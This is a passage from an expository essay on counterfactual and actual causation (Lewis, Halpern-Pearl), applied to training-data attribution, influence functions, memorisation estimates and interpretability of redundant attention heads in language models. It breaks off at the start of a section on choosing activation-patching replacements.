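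So an engineer who has the log can make a claim about that one run and check it by rerunning, provided the change she asks about leaves the run's random choices meaningful. Without the log, she may have to give a probability, though there is still a fact about which order the run used. Some changes require random choices that the original run never made. If the team had built a network with twice as many weights, the recorded starting values would cover only half of them, and the original run wouldn't determine the rest. Unless the engineer adds a rule for choosing those values, she can only describe the distribution of runs that the larger network would have produced. A team deciding what to train next can also only describe a distribution, since its next run will have its own seed.

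## Effects with more than one sufficient cause

An engineer with the full log of a run can still reach the wrong conclusion by changing one thing at a time. In the training run with two examples and a threshold of 0.2, the behaviour would still have occurred if either label alone had been 0, and would have disappeared only if both had been 0. So the behaviour doesn't depend on either label alone, but it would be odd to conclude that neither contributed to it.

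This section is about actual causes, the events that brought about a particular outcome. Lawyers often use the but-for test, on which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails in cases of overdetermination and preemption. An effect is overdetermined if several causes are each enough for it and all of them run their course, as with the two labels. In preemption, several events would each have been enough, but one takes effect first and stops the others from doing so.

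### Lewis's chains of dependence

Lewis's 1973 theory of causation extends the but-for test. An event e depends on an event c if e would not have occurred without c, and c is a cause of e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires, and the second, seeing this, holds back. Without the first assassin, the second would have fired and the dictator would still have died. But the bullet in flight depended on the first assassin's taking aim, and the death depended on the bullet, because by then the second assassin had given up. The first assassin's taking aim is therefore a cause of the death, while the second's is not, because no such chain leads from it to the death.

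Chains of dependence don't help if the backup is still under way when the effect occurs. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and hers hits first with his close behind. At every point in her rock's flight, his would have shattered the bottle without hers, so no event between her throw and the shattering can complete a chain. The theory therefore fails to count her throw as a cause.

Treating every chain of dependence as causation can also count too many things as causes. In an example from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and then walks on. He ducks because of the boulder and walks on because he ducked, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused him to walk on. Lewis accepted that it did. He thought people were confusing what boulders generally do with what this one did.

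The same thing can happen in training. Suppose the first label was 0 and the second was 1, so the final weight was 0.5 and the behaviour occurred. The first label worked against the behaviour, since a label of 1 would have given a final weight of 0.75. But the final weight depends on the first label, and the behaviour depends on the final weight, because a weight of 0 would have prevented it. If we count a step in the chain whenever a different value of one variable would have changed the next, a chain leads from the first label to the behaviour, even though the label worked against it.

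Lewis considered several ways to handle Suzy's throw. One was to say that a slightly later shattering would have been a different event, so the actual shattering does depend on her throw. He rejected this because it counts too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of his death. In 1986 he suggested that a process also counts as causal if an exact copy of it would show the dependence in surroundings without Billy. But suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers obey the major because he outranks the sergeant. The sergeant's order may set off a complete process too, and a copy of that process without the major would show dependence, so his order would also count as a cause.

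In 2000 Lewis replaced dependence with influence. One event influences another if small changes to whether, when or how the first occurs would change whether, when or how the second occurs. A chain of influence links a cause to its effect. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have shattered differently, while a lighter rock from Billy would have made no difference. If the major had given a different order, the soldiers would have followed it, but they would not have followed a different order from the sergeant.

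But if Billy had thrown much earlier, his rock would have hit first. Lewis has to say that this change is too large to count, which requires a measure of distance between versions of an event. His theory also brings back the problem of too many causes. In an example from Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, but most people wouldn't say that it caused the fire.

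### Holding facts fixed

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 that uses causal models. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions, where X may be one variable or several:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables with actual values w, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ and W had still been w.
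3. No smaller part of X = x meets the second condition.

The second condition is the but-for test, except that we may hold other facts fixed while we change the suspected cause. In the rock example, let ST be 1 if Suzy throws and SH be 1 if her rock hits the intact bottle. Let BT and BH be the same for Billy, and let BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are SH = ST, BH = BT × (1 − SH) and BS = max(SH, BH).

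| Supposition | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Billy's rock didn't hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar argument works for Billy's throw. Suzy's rock hit the bottle, so the bottle shatters without his throw whatever facts we hold fixed. The two throws together aren't a cause either, because Suzy's throw meets the second condition by itself.

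In the training run with a threshold of 0.2, neither label is a cause by itself. Changing just one leaves the weight at 0.25 or more, and holding the other label or the intermediate weight at its actual value doesn't lower it. Changing both removes the behaviour, so the pair is a cause and each label is what Halpern calls part of a cause. The filter setting is a cause by itself, since turning the filter off changes both labels.

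Earlier versions of the definition allowed W to take values it didn't actually have, subject to some restrictions. We could then set the second label to 0 and find that the behaviour depends on the first, so each label would be a cause. Halpern sees an advantage in the modified definition's answer, because it distinguishes a forest that burns if there is lightning or a match from one that needs both. The lightning and the match are each a cause only in the second forest. The modified definition can be unwieldy with many contributors, though. *What caused what?* (2017) discusses Halpern's example of a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. Each vote is a cause under the earlier versions, whereas under the modified definition each of the 462 possible sets of six votes is a cause.

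The modified definition can also exclude real contributions. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under this definition, Jane's dose is not even part of a cause of his death, because changing Julie's dose to nothing is enough to save him. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, saving Bob would require changing both doses, so Jane's dose becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's contribution should depend on what Julie could have done instead.

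With a threshold of 0.4, the two labels are like Jane and Julie. Changing the second label to 0 removes the behaviour, so the first label isn't part of a cause, even though it added 0.25 to the final weight. If the second label's only alternative were 0.5, changing either label alone would leave a weight of 0.5, but changing both would leave 0.25, so the pair would be a cause. An engineer who wants to divide credit among training examples may therefore do better to measure how much each adds to the weight.

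The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose we add variables to the first forest for whether it burned because of lightning only, the match only, or both. In fact it burned because of both. If we hold the other two variables at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who adds these variables must care how the fire came about. He claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) reports one example where he agrees that it gives the wrong verdict. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Vervoort and Nikolaev quote the conclusion of a 2013 survey by L. A. Paul and Hall that there was "no reasonably successful reduction of the causal relation".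 Their own wider definition covers many of the survey's cases but not all.

### The same definition without equations

Nothing in the second condition requires an equation. Halpern and Pass restate the definition for any theory that says which counterfactuals are true, including Lewis's and Stalnaker's. A is a cause of B if:

1. A and B are both true.
2. Some true statement C is such that if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false.
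3. No weaker statement that follows from A also meets the second condition.

We have to choose in advance which statements may serve as C, because otherwise everything that happened would count as a cause of everything else. Suppose Bob sneezed and a bomb exploded. The statement "Bob sneezed or the bomb didn't explode" is true, because he sneezed. If he hadn't sneezed and this statement had still been true, the bomb wouldn't have exploded, so using the statement as C would make his sneeze count as a cause of the explosion.

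Their Theorem 4.5 concerns orderings of worlds that match an acyclic causal model and keep its context fixed. For these orderings, the restated definition agrees with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition if C may contain statements that variables have their actual values and statements that X has either its actual value or one particular alternative.

The two labels show why we need the second kind. In Lewis's framework, supposing that the pair is different means supposing that the labels were not both 1. In the closest such world, only one of them is normally 0, and the behaviour still occurs. If we hold fixed that the labels were either both 1 or both 0, they must both be 0, and the behaviour disappears. The pair then counts as a cause, as it should. But we can't use the same statement to test the first label alone, because it would force the second label to change too. The first label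 would then count as a cause by itself, and the pair would fail the third condition. Halpern and Pass's formal definition uses one set of statements for both tests, so it seems to need this restriction.

Leaving out the second kind of statement can change whether something counts as a cause. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. On the Halpern-Pearl definition, his running away is a cause, because he could have entered the right code instead. If C may only give the actual values of variables, the answer depends on what he would have entered in the closest world where he stays. His running away is a cause if he knew the code, but not if he would have entered a wrong one. Halpern and Pass find this answer more reasonable when the code is long. For a one-digit code, they think the Halpern-Pearl answer is arguably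 better, since Bob could try every digit.

Training data raises the same problem. Suppose an engineer tests whether a document caused some behaviour by considering every text that could have stood in its place. One of those texts, which nobody would ever have written, might have prevented the behaviour. The document would then count as a cause, even if deleting it or replacing it with an ordinary text would have made no difference. Lewis avoids this by asking what would have been there instead, and a causal model avoids it if it includes only realistic alternatives.

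The choice of statements also determines whether we allow backtracking. Suppose that in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, Suzy doesn't either. Then the bottle survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering. We can forbid backtracking by requiring C to include the actual context, which fixes whether Suzy throws, or allow some of it by fixing only some of the earlier facts. In the training run, if a first label of 0 means that the filter was off, the first label is a cause by itself, but it isn't if we hold fixed that the filter was on.

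Holding facts fixed therefore seems to be the step that solves Suzy and Billy's case, and it doesn't require a causal model. The philosopher Stephen Yablo developed a similar theory in 2002 without structural equations. Lewis's analysis also makes the crucial counterfactual true, since the bottle is intact in the closest world where Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still doesn't hit. But a causal model also supplies a short list of variables, which limits the facts we may hold fixed. A follower of Lewis who adopts the new definition needs some other way to exclude statements like the one about Bob's sneeze.

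### Redundancy inside trained networks

Researchers who study how a trained network produces its outputs have the same difficulty. They often overwrite an internal value during a run (activation patching) or remove a component's contribution (ablation), then measure the change in output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that changing components one at a time misses redundant causes, and that researchers wrongly assume that if C depends on B and B depends on A, then C depends on A.

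Suppose two neurons each raise the activity of a third almost to its maximum. Removing either one changes little, so a search that tests neurons one by one may discard both. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet found a clear case of such simultaneous causes in a large language model. Components' effects usually add together, so each one's contribution can be measured. But whether causes look redundant can depend on what one measures. In the training run, each label's effect on the final weight is easy to measure, but at a threshold of 0.2 neither label alone affects whether the behaviour occurs.

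Mueller illustrates chains with Hall's boulder and then a case from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Samuel Marks and colleagues had mapped the internal features that lead the model to continue a numbered list with "4". One feature in a later layer promoted the next item in a sequence, but the map showed nothing leading to it. Mueller repeated the analysis to explain that feature's activity instead of the model's answer. The new map showed features for particular numbers feeding into features for lists of numbers, and then into features for increasing sequences. A search that keeps only components with a noticeable effect on the final answer can miss these steps. But including every local step would make the map unreadable, and the new one already contained features for citations that probably do little to explain the counting.

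Halpern gives conditions under which dependence carries over from A to C through B. Every path from A to C must go through B, and A must be able to bring about every value that B can take. The training run is a counterexample to Mueller's suggestion that the first condition, a bottleneck, may be enough. Every path from the first label to the behaviour goes through the final weight, but with the second label at 1, the first label can only make that weight 0.5 or 0.75, both of which are above 0.2.

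### Backup heads

Researchers already knew of preemption in language models when Mueller wrote. Kevin Wang and colleagues had studied how the 2019 model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They found three attention heads (components that move information between words) that help produce "Mary". When they removed these heads, others took over. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, who studied it in 2024 as self-repair, found several contributing mechanisms and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

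*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect by the margin between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John". Removing the three main heads lowers this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

One of their tests closely matches the second condition of the Halpern-Pearl definition. They removed the main heads while holding the backup heads at their original outputs, much as we held Billy's rock at "doesn't hit". Removing the main heads alone lowered the margin by 0.28. Holding the backup heads fixed as well lowered it by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85, so removal alone understates the main heads' effect by a factor of about three.

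Gong and colleagues look for unidentified backup heads by measuring how much removing each head changes the output, first with the main heads present and then with them gone. They rank heads by how much this effect grows. A known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best standard method that leaves the main heads in place. The result depends on which heads they remove first. When they instead start by removing other sets of three heads whose removal does similar damage, the figure falls to 40 per cent, no better than guessing.

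The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight of them, the heads this method selected explained more than randomly chosen heads. They explained more than the next most relevant heads of the same type, a stricter comparison, in only five of the eight.

### Whether the backups were idle

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea of a backup that switches on. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured the contribution E of other components to the correct verdict, which roughly followed a straight line:

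E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. If "own" is 1 and γ is −2, the component lowers the score by 1 in the normal model and raises it by 1 when the signal is removed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

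If they are right, the comparison with Billy is misleading. His rock affects the bottle only when Suzy's is absent, whereas a counterweight acts all the time. Removing the main signal also removes the opposition to it, so the output changes by less than the signal's own contribution. Gong and colleagues' figures also support this view, since their backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the normal model and contributed more as more of the main heads were removed. A straight line over this range doesn't exclude other smooth responses, and true-or-false judgements are only one kind of task. Still, the result is a reason to measure a component at several strengths before calling it a backup.

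Some circuits may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the whole set of connections that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then searched for another set that could do the same job and found almost nothing. The search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

### Testing causes together

We can rank heads after removing the main ones only if we already know which those are. With two equal causes, neither shows up first. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions, by removing a component where it is active and adding it where it is not. In the training run, we can start with both labels at 0, where the behaviour is absent. Changing only the first label to 1 gives a weight of 0.25, and changing only the second gives 0.5. Both weights are above 0.2, so each label is enough by itself. In this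 test, as in the older Halpern-Pearl definitions, we consider each cause in a situation where the other is absent.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts connections into three types by both removing and restoring inputs. In an AND gate, all the inputs are necessary, as when wet wood needs both lightning and a match to catch fire. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input adds something, as each label does to the final weight. Removing one input at a time reveals AND gates but can miss OR gates, while restoring one at a time does the reverse.

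A single number per component cannot represent all of this. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the effect measured by patching one component also includes its interactions with others. In the GPT-2 circuit, a component whose importance depends on others can look irrelevant or far more important than it is. They find that changing the estimate or grouping components differently leads to other predictable failures.

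Testing every combination is the only method certain to find all the redundant causes, but there are soon too many combinations to test. Twenty components have about a million combinations. A million training examples have about 500 billion pairs, and each pair would need its own training run.

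## Estimating the effect of training data and training choices

When a training run takes little compute, an engineer can measure an example's contribution by leaving it out and training again. She has to decide what counts as leaving it out and keep the random choices the same, but the rest is computation. The result is consistent with both Lewis's analysis and the interventionist account, and she needs little from either to obtain it.

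Testing each of a million training examples this way would take a million runs, and developers may be able to afford only one run of a large language model. They then need a substitute for retraining, and a theory of counterfactuals would be more useful if it specified what that substitute should be.

### Estimating a rerun from the finished model

The oldest substitute is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to neural networks in 2017. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. The loss L(θ, z) measures how badly the model does on example z. Instead of deleting z all at once, we lower its weight by a small amount ε and minimise

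Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − ε L(θ, z)

At ε = 0 this is the original objective, and at ε = 1/N the loss on z has dropped out. Write θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise Q. The slope is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

H θ′(0) − ∇L(θ*, z) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. We solve for θ′(0), the rate at which the best parameters move, and extend it in a straight line to ε = 1/N:

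θ without z ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Everything on the right-hand side can be computed from the finished model and its data. For example, suppose a single weight w is fitted to the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0 with loss ½(w − y)². The best weight is the mean of the labels, 0.75. H is 1, and the slope of the loss on the last example is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. The formula therefore estimates that training without that example would give a weight of 0.75 + 0.75/4, or about 0.94. The correct answer is 1, the mean of the remaining labels. The estimate is off because the formula divides by N, while the exact calculation divides by N − 1. With a thousand examples, the error would be negligible.

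The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. It also assumes that training has reached this minimum, and that a straight-line approximation is accurate as far as 1/N. Neural networks usually violate the assumptions about the loss and about reaching the minimum. Our run with two examples stops before the minimum, at a weight of 0.75, while the best weight for two labels of 1 is 1. If we use the formula anyway to replace one label of 1 with a 0, it gives a weight of 0.25 whichever label we replace, because it uses the final weight and ignores the order in which training read the examples. Retraining gives 0.25 if we replace the second label but 0.5 if we replace the first.

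### An accurate answer to another question

Researchers had found that influence functions often predict retraining poorly in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the reason by training networks, deleting 20 random examples one at a time, and splitting the error into five parts. Two of them are ordinary approximation errors, from the straight line and from the shortcuts needed to invert a huge matrix. These turned out to be small. The other three come from differences between the formula and a rerun:

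- The formula describes a change that begins from the finished weights, while a rerun begins from the original starting weights.
- To make H invertible, practitioners add a "damping" term, which also keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- The formula treats the finished weights as optimal, although further training would have changed them even with every example in place.

Bae and colleagues then wrote down the counterfactual that the formula does approximate, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of weights θ that minimises

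(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, x_i), f(θ_s, x_i)) − ε L(θ, z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

where θ_s stands for the finished weights and f for the network's predictions. The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the training data, with D measuring the size of each change. The second rewards doing worse on z, and the third penalises moving the weights. The table shows how closely influence estimates of the change in test loss correlated with three ways of measuring it, for networks that classify handwritten digits.

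| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual figures are rough because there were so few deletions, and one of the rank correlations with the PBRF is only 0.52. But the last column clearly differs from the other two.

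The PBRF is a little like Lewis's analysis, since it picks out the network most similar to the actual one that does worse on z. But it measures similarity to the finished weights, which is the wrong comparison for Lewis because those weights are an effect of the training data. A network chosen to stay close to them is more like Fine's world where Nixon presses the button and the wire fails. Perhaps no training run would produce such a network. An engineer who wants to know what the run would have produced therefore has reason to reject the PBRF on either account.

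It can still help to find mislabelled examples, as Bae and colleagues show. They regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance that anyone studying a single example would rather exclude. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) takes the same view and presents its estimates for language models as approximations of the PBRF. So even if such an estimate ranks a forum post as highly influential, the model might have behaved the same if it had never trained on the post.

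### Differentiating the whole run

A better substitute for retraining uses the equation for every update, and we can work it out by hand for two examples. Give each update a multiplier that works as K did earlier, k1 for the first and k2 for the second. With both labels at 1, the equations are

- w1 = 0.5 × k1
- w2 = w1 + 0.5 × k2 × (1 − w1)

Together they give w2 = 0.5k1 + 0.5k2 − 0.25k1k2. At the actual values, k1 = k2 = 1, the final weight is 0.75 and its slope with respect to either k is 0.25. A linear estimate from these slopes correctly gives a weight of 0.5 if one example is removed. If both are removed, it gives 0.25 instead of the true value of 0, because it leaves out the interaction between the examples.

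*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this for real networks. The method goes backwards through the recorded run, step by step, and computes how much a slight change in each example's weight would change the final output. It uses a technique from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which handled models with up to 2 billion parameters. *MAGIC* also fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so its predictions are about one particular model rather than the average of many runs.

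To test the method, they removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual losses put the retrained models in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. With 1 per cent of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

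*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic, Ilyas and colleagues, 2026) later reported somewhat lower agreement for CIFAR-10, at 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. Such a decline is expected of a straight-line prediction. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages, agreement was above 0.99 at both levels of removal.

The engineer needs a separate pass back through training for each prediction she wants to explain, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as the original run. That is far less than a million reruns would take, but the total becomes large if she wants to explain thousands of answers. Chen and colleagues tried to cover 500 answers with 50 backward passes, and agreement at 1 per cent removal fell to 0.34 for the classifier and 0.39 for the language model. The method also requires smooth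 training, in which a slight change to the data weights changes the slopes only slightly, and many standard procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often meet it by training normally for a few hundred steps and analysing only what came afterwards, but then the method can't measure the effect of the earliest data. In both language models the researchers analysed only fine-tuning, so these results don't show that the method would work on the whole training of a large model.

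The causal model contributes something here, because the method differentiates the model's equations. Lewis would presumably not have objected, since the program is part of how the world works and someone who accepts his analysis can do the same calculation. But a list of update equations is almost the calculation itself, and nothing in the phrase "the closest world where the example is absent" suggests it.

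### When records are enough

Sometimes an engineer can't afford to retrain a model and doesn't have a full record of its updates. She may have only a few saved versions and a list of its training data. Economists and epidemiologists are used to such limits, since they can't rerun a recession or an epidemic. They say an effect is identified if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. The recovery rates of the 700 patients did not by themselves identify the drug's effect.

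*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to memorisation, defined as the effect that training on a text has on how well the model predicts that text. A common test is whether the model can complete the text from its opening words. This test relies on the assumption that the model couldn't do so without having trained on the text, which is safer for long and unusual texts than for short and simple ones. For example, a model might be able to complete a list of the months without having trained on that particular document.

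Comparing the texts in a training batch with texts held out of training is better, but it can still mislead. Here are some invented average scores, where a higher number means that the model finds the texts more likely:

| | Just before training on the batch | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | −52 | −45 | 7 |
| Held-out texts | −50 | −46 | 4 |

Comparing only the later scores gives an estimated effect of 1. But the texts in the batch were harder to begin with, perhaps because the developers removed repeated texts from the training set but not from the held-out set. Difficulty is then a confounder, because it differs between the two groups and also affects the scores. The change in the batch's scores alone gives an estimate of 7, which includes the effect of what the model learned about language in general. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change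 in the held-out scores from the change in the batch's scores, which gives 7 − 4 = 3.

This estimate assumes that without training on the batch, the model would have improved as much, on average, on the batch's texts as it did on the held-out texts. This is true on average if the developers assigned texts to the two groups at random. It can be true even if one group is harder, but not if the model also improves faster on harder texts. The estimate also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which the order of the updates guarantees as long as the model hasn't already trained on a copy.

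Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models, a set of public language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers had saved versions throughout training. They scored about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 points in training. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. A batch's immediate effect was stronger early in training, when the step size was larger, but by the end of the first pass through the data the models had forgotten many early batches and retained the last ones best. The pattern in a model with 410 million parameters was a good predictor of the pattern in the largest. The study required no retraining, only enough computing power to run the saved models.

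The estimates are averages over groups of texts, so they can't show whether a model memorised one particular document. They also leave out most of what an engineer would want to know about the model's advice on drug doses. If a batch of forum posts made the model more willing to give such advice in general, that change might hardly show up in how well it predicts those posts.

### A cutoff in the vocabulary

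Language models process text in pieces called tokens. "Hello" is one token if the vocabulary chosen by the developers contains it; otherwise it may be split into "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability a trained model would have assigned to the letters of "hello" if the word had not been in its vocabulary.

Comparing words in the vocabulary with words outside it can overstate the effect of being in the vocabulary, because common tokeniser-building methods choose tokens partly by how often they occur, and models also predict common words better. Suppose that being in the vocabulary adds 2 to a word's log-probability, and that every 10,000 places down the ranking of candidates subtracts 1. If the first 32,000 candidates are in the vocabulary, they are on average 32,000 places above the next 32,000. Comparing the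 two groups would then give a difference of 2 + 3.2 = 5.2, which corresponds to a probability about 180 times as high, when the true effect is a factor of about 7.

The solution is a regression discontinuity design, which compares candidates close to the cutoff. A candidate ranked 31,990th is similar to one ranked 32,010th, but only the first gets its own token. The researchers fit a smooth trend to log-probability by rank and measure how far it jumps at the cutoff. They assume that there would have been no jump without the difference in treatment. This assumption is plausible because developers choose the vocabulary size in advance, usually as a round number.

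The researchers trained their own models because the developers of public models rarely publish which candidates just missed the cutoff. In a model with 57 million parameters, the estimated average log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for strings without one. This difference of 2.88 means that having its own token makes a string about 17 times as probable. With 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 candidates and became stable with at least 1,000 on each side of the cutoff.

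Strictly, the result applies only near the cutoff. It doesn't show how the model would treat "the" if it had to spell the word out in pieces, though the trend on both sides was nearly flat, which suggests the effect extends somewhat further. The design also estimates the effect for the particular model, whereas training many models with different vocabularies would give only an average over models of that kind.

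### Potential outcomes without equations

Both studies use the statistician Donald Rubin's potential outcomes rather than structural equations. In this framework, every text has one score if the model trains on it and another if it doesn't. These scores are treated as basic, so no causal model has to generate them. The effect is the difference between the two scores. Researchers can observe only one of them, so they need assumptions to infer the average of the other. If that is enough to estimate effects from records, causal models may seem unnecessary even for the job they are supposed to do best.

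Pearl says that the two frameworks are interchangeable. The methodologist Keith Markus disputed this in 2021, in a comparison of Rubin, Lewis and Pearl. *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks* (Weinberger 2022) sets out and criticises his argument. Markus calls two frameworks weakly equivalent if one can give the other's formulas some interpretation of its own, and strongly equivalent if they express the same things in different ways. He argues that Galles and Pearl showed at most weak equivalence between Pearl's framework and Lewis's. Weinberger agrees, because Lewis treats possible worlds as more basic than causes. Markus also thinks that Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks aren't strongly equivalent, but Weinberger disagrees.

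Markus argues that if one of Pearl's models has no link between the background factors of two variables, it excludes a hidden common cause, while the matching model of Rubin's can leave the matter open. Weinberger answers that Pearl can draw a different model, with a two-headed arrow where there might be a hidden common cause. He thinks we should ask whether each framework can describe a given situation, not whether their models match one to one. Markus also points out that someone who adopts a false causal model must accept false counterfactuals, whereas Rubin's notation can refer to an outcome without committing anyone to a model of it. Weinberger replies that a correct causal model would describe the same person equally well.

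He thinks the real disagreement is about how much a researcher should have to commit to. The principle of consistency is a good example. Under this principle, if someone actually received a treatment, what happened to them is what would have happened if they had received it. For Lewis this follows from the fact that every world is closest to itself, and for Pearl it is a theorem. But suppose a voluntary job programme helps those who join, while people forced to join would resent it and learn nothing. Pearl would say that a model on which the programme simply raises employability is wrong. Some of Rubin's followers prefer to study the voluntary programme and take no position on the compulsory one, so they treat consistency as an assumption to check in each case. An engineer could similarly study the effect of forum posts scattered through a web crawl, without claiming to know what the same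 posts would do if a team added them all in one block.

The frameworks can also give different numbers when people use them carelessly. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (De Lara, 2023) gives an example in which two analysts study whether an employer's scoring of applicants is fair to women. To add numbers to the example, suppose being a man adds 2 points of work experience because of inequalities earlier in life, each point of experience adds 1 to the score, and being a man adds another 1 directly. The first analyst intervenes on gender in a causal model, lets experience change with it, and finds a difference of 3. The second assumes, as is standard with potential outcomes, that gender is as good as random among people with the same experience, then compares such people and finds a difference of 1.

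Both calculations fit the same data, but the first measures the total effect and the second measures only the direct effect. De Lara shows that the two methods generally agree only if the treatment doesn't affect the variables held fixed. The same mistake is easy to make with training records. If a data filter also shrinks the dataset, comparing filtered and unfiltered runs of equal size leaves out any effect the filter has through dataset size. Rubin's potential outcomes can express the total effect too, but an arrow from the filter to dataset size would have made the problem visible to the analyst, while a list of independence assumptions might not have.

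So the objection is mostly right about the two studies by Lesci and colleagues. The researchers needed to know how the shuffling and the cutoff worked, which is causal knowledge, but they didn't need equations for it. The objection is less persuasive for *MAGIC*, which needs the update rule, or for a problem with many variables, where it is hard to tell what to hold fixed without a diagram.

### What Lewis can contribute

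Lewis wanted to explain what makes a counterfactual true, and later what causation is. He didn't intend his analysis to provide a method of estimation, and it doesn't. A theory can succeed at his task without specifying how to estimate effects or which records to keep, so these methods are no evidence against his analysis.

Lewis's analysis can still help clarify what is being estimated. Rubin's notation presupposes that a text the model trained on has a definite score for the case where it didn't. On Lewis's analysis, there is a definite score if the score is the same in all the closest worlds where the text was held out. That is a reasonable assumption for a deterministic program with a fixed seed, provided we also specify what replaces the text in the batch. If a truly random device chooses the replacement, there may be no definite score, as with the random shuffle. Lesci and colleagues'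 results can still hold in that case because they estimate averages, but a claim that the model would have given one particular text a score of exactly −46 might not.

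## Changing the internal states of a trained network

An engineer can find out exactly what a trained network would have output if one of its internal values had been different. When the network processes an input, it computes a series of numbers, called activations, using fixed rules to calculate each one from earlier ones. These rules are the equations of a causal model whose exogenous variables are the inputs. To intervene on this model, the engineer overwrites an activation partway through the computation and lets the rest run as usual.

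She still has to choose the new value, and then work out what the result tells her about how the network normally operates.

### Choosing the replacement

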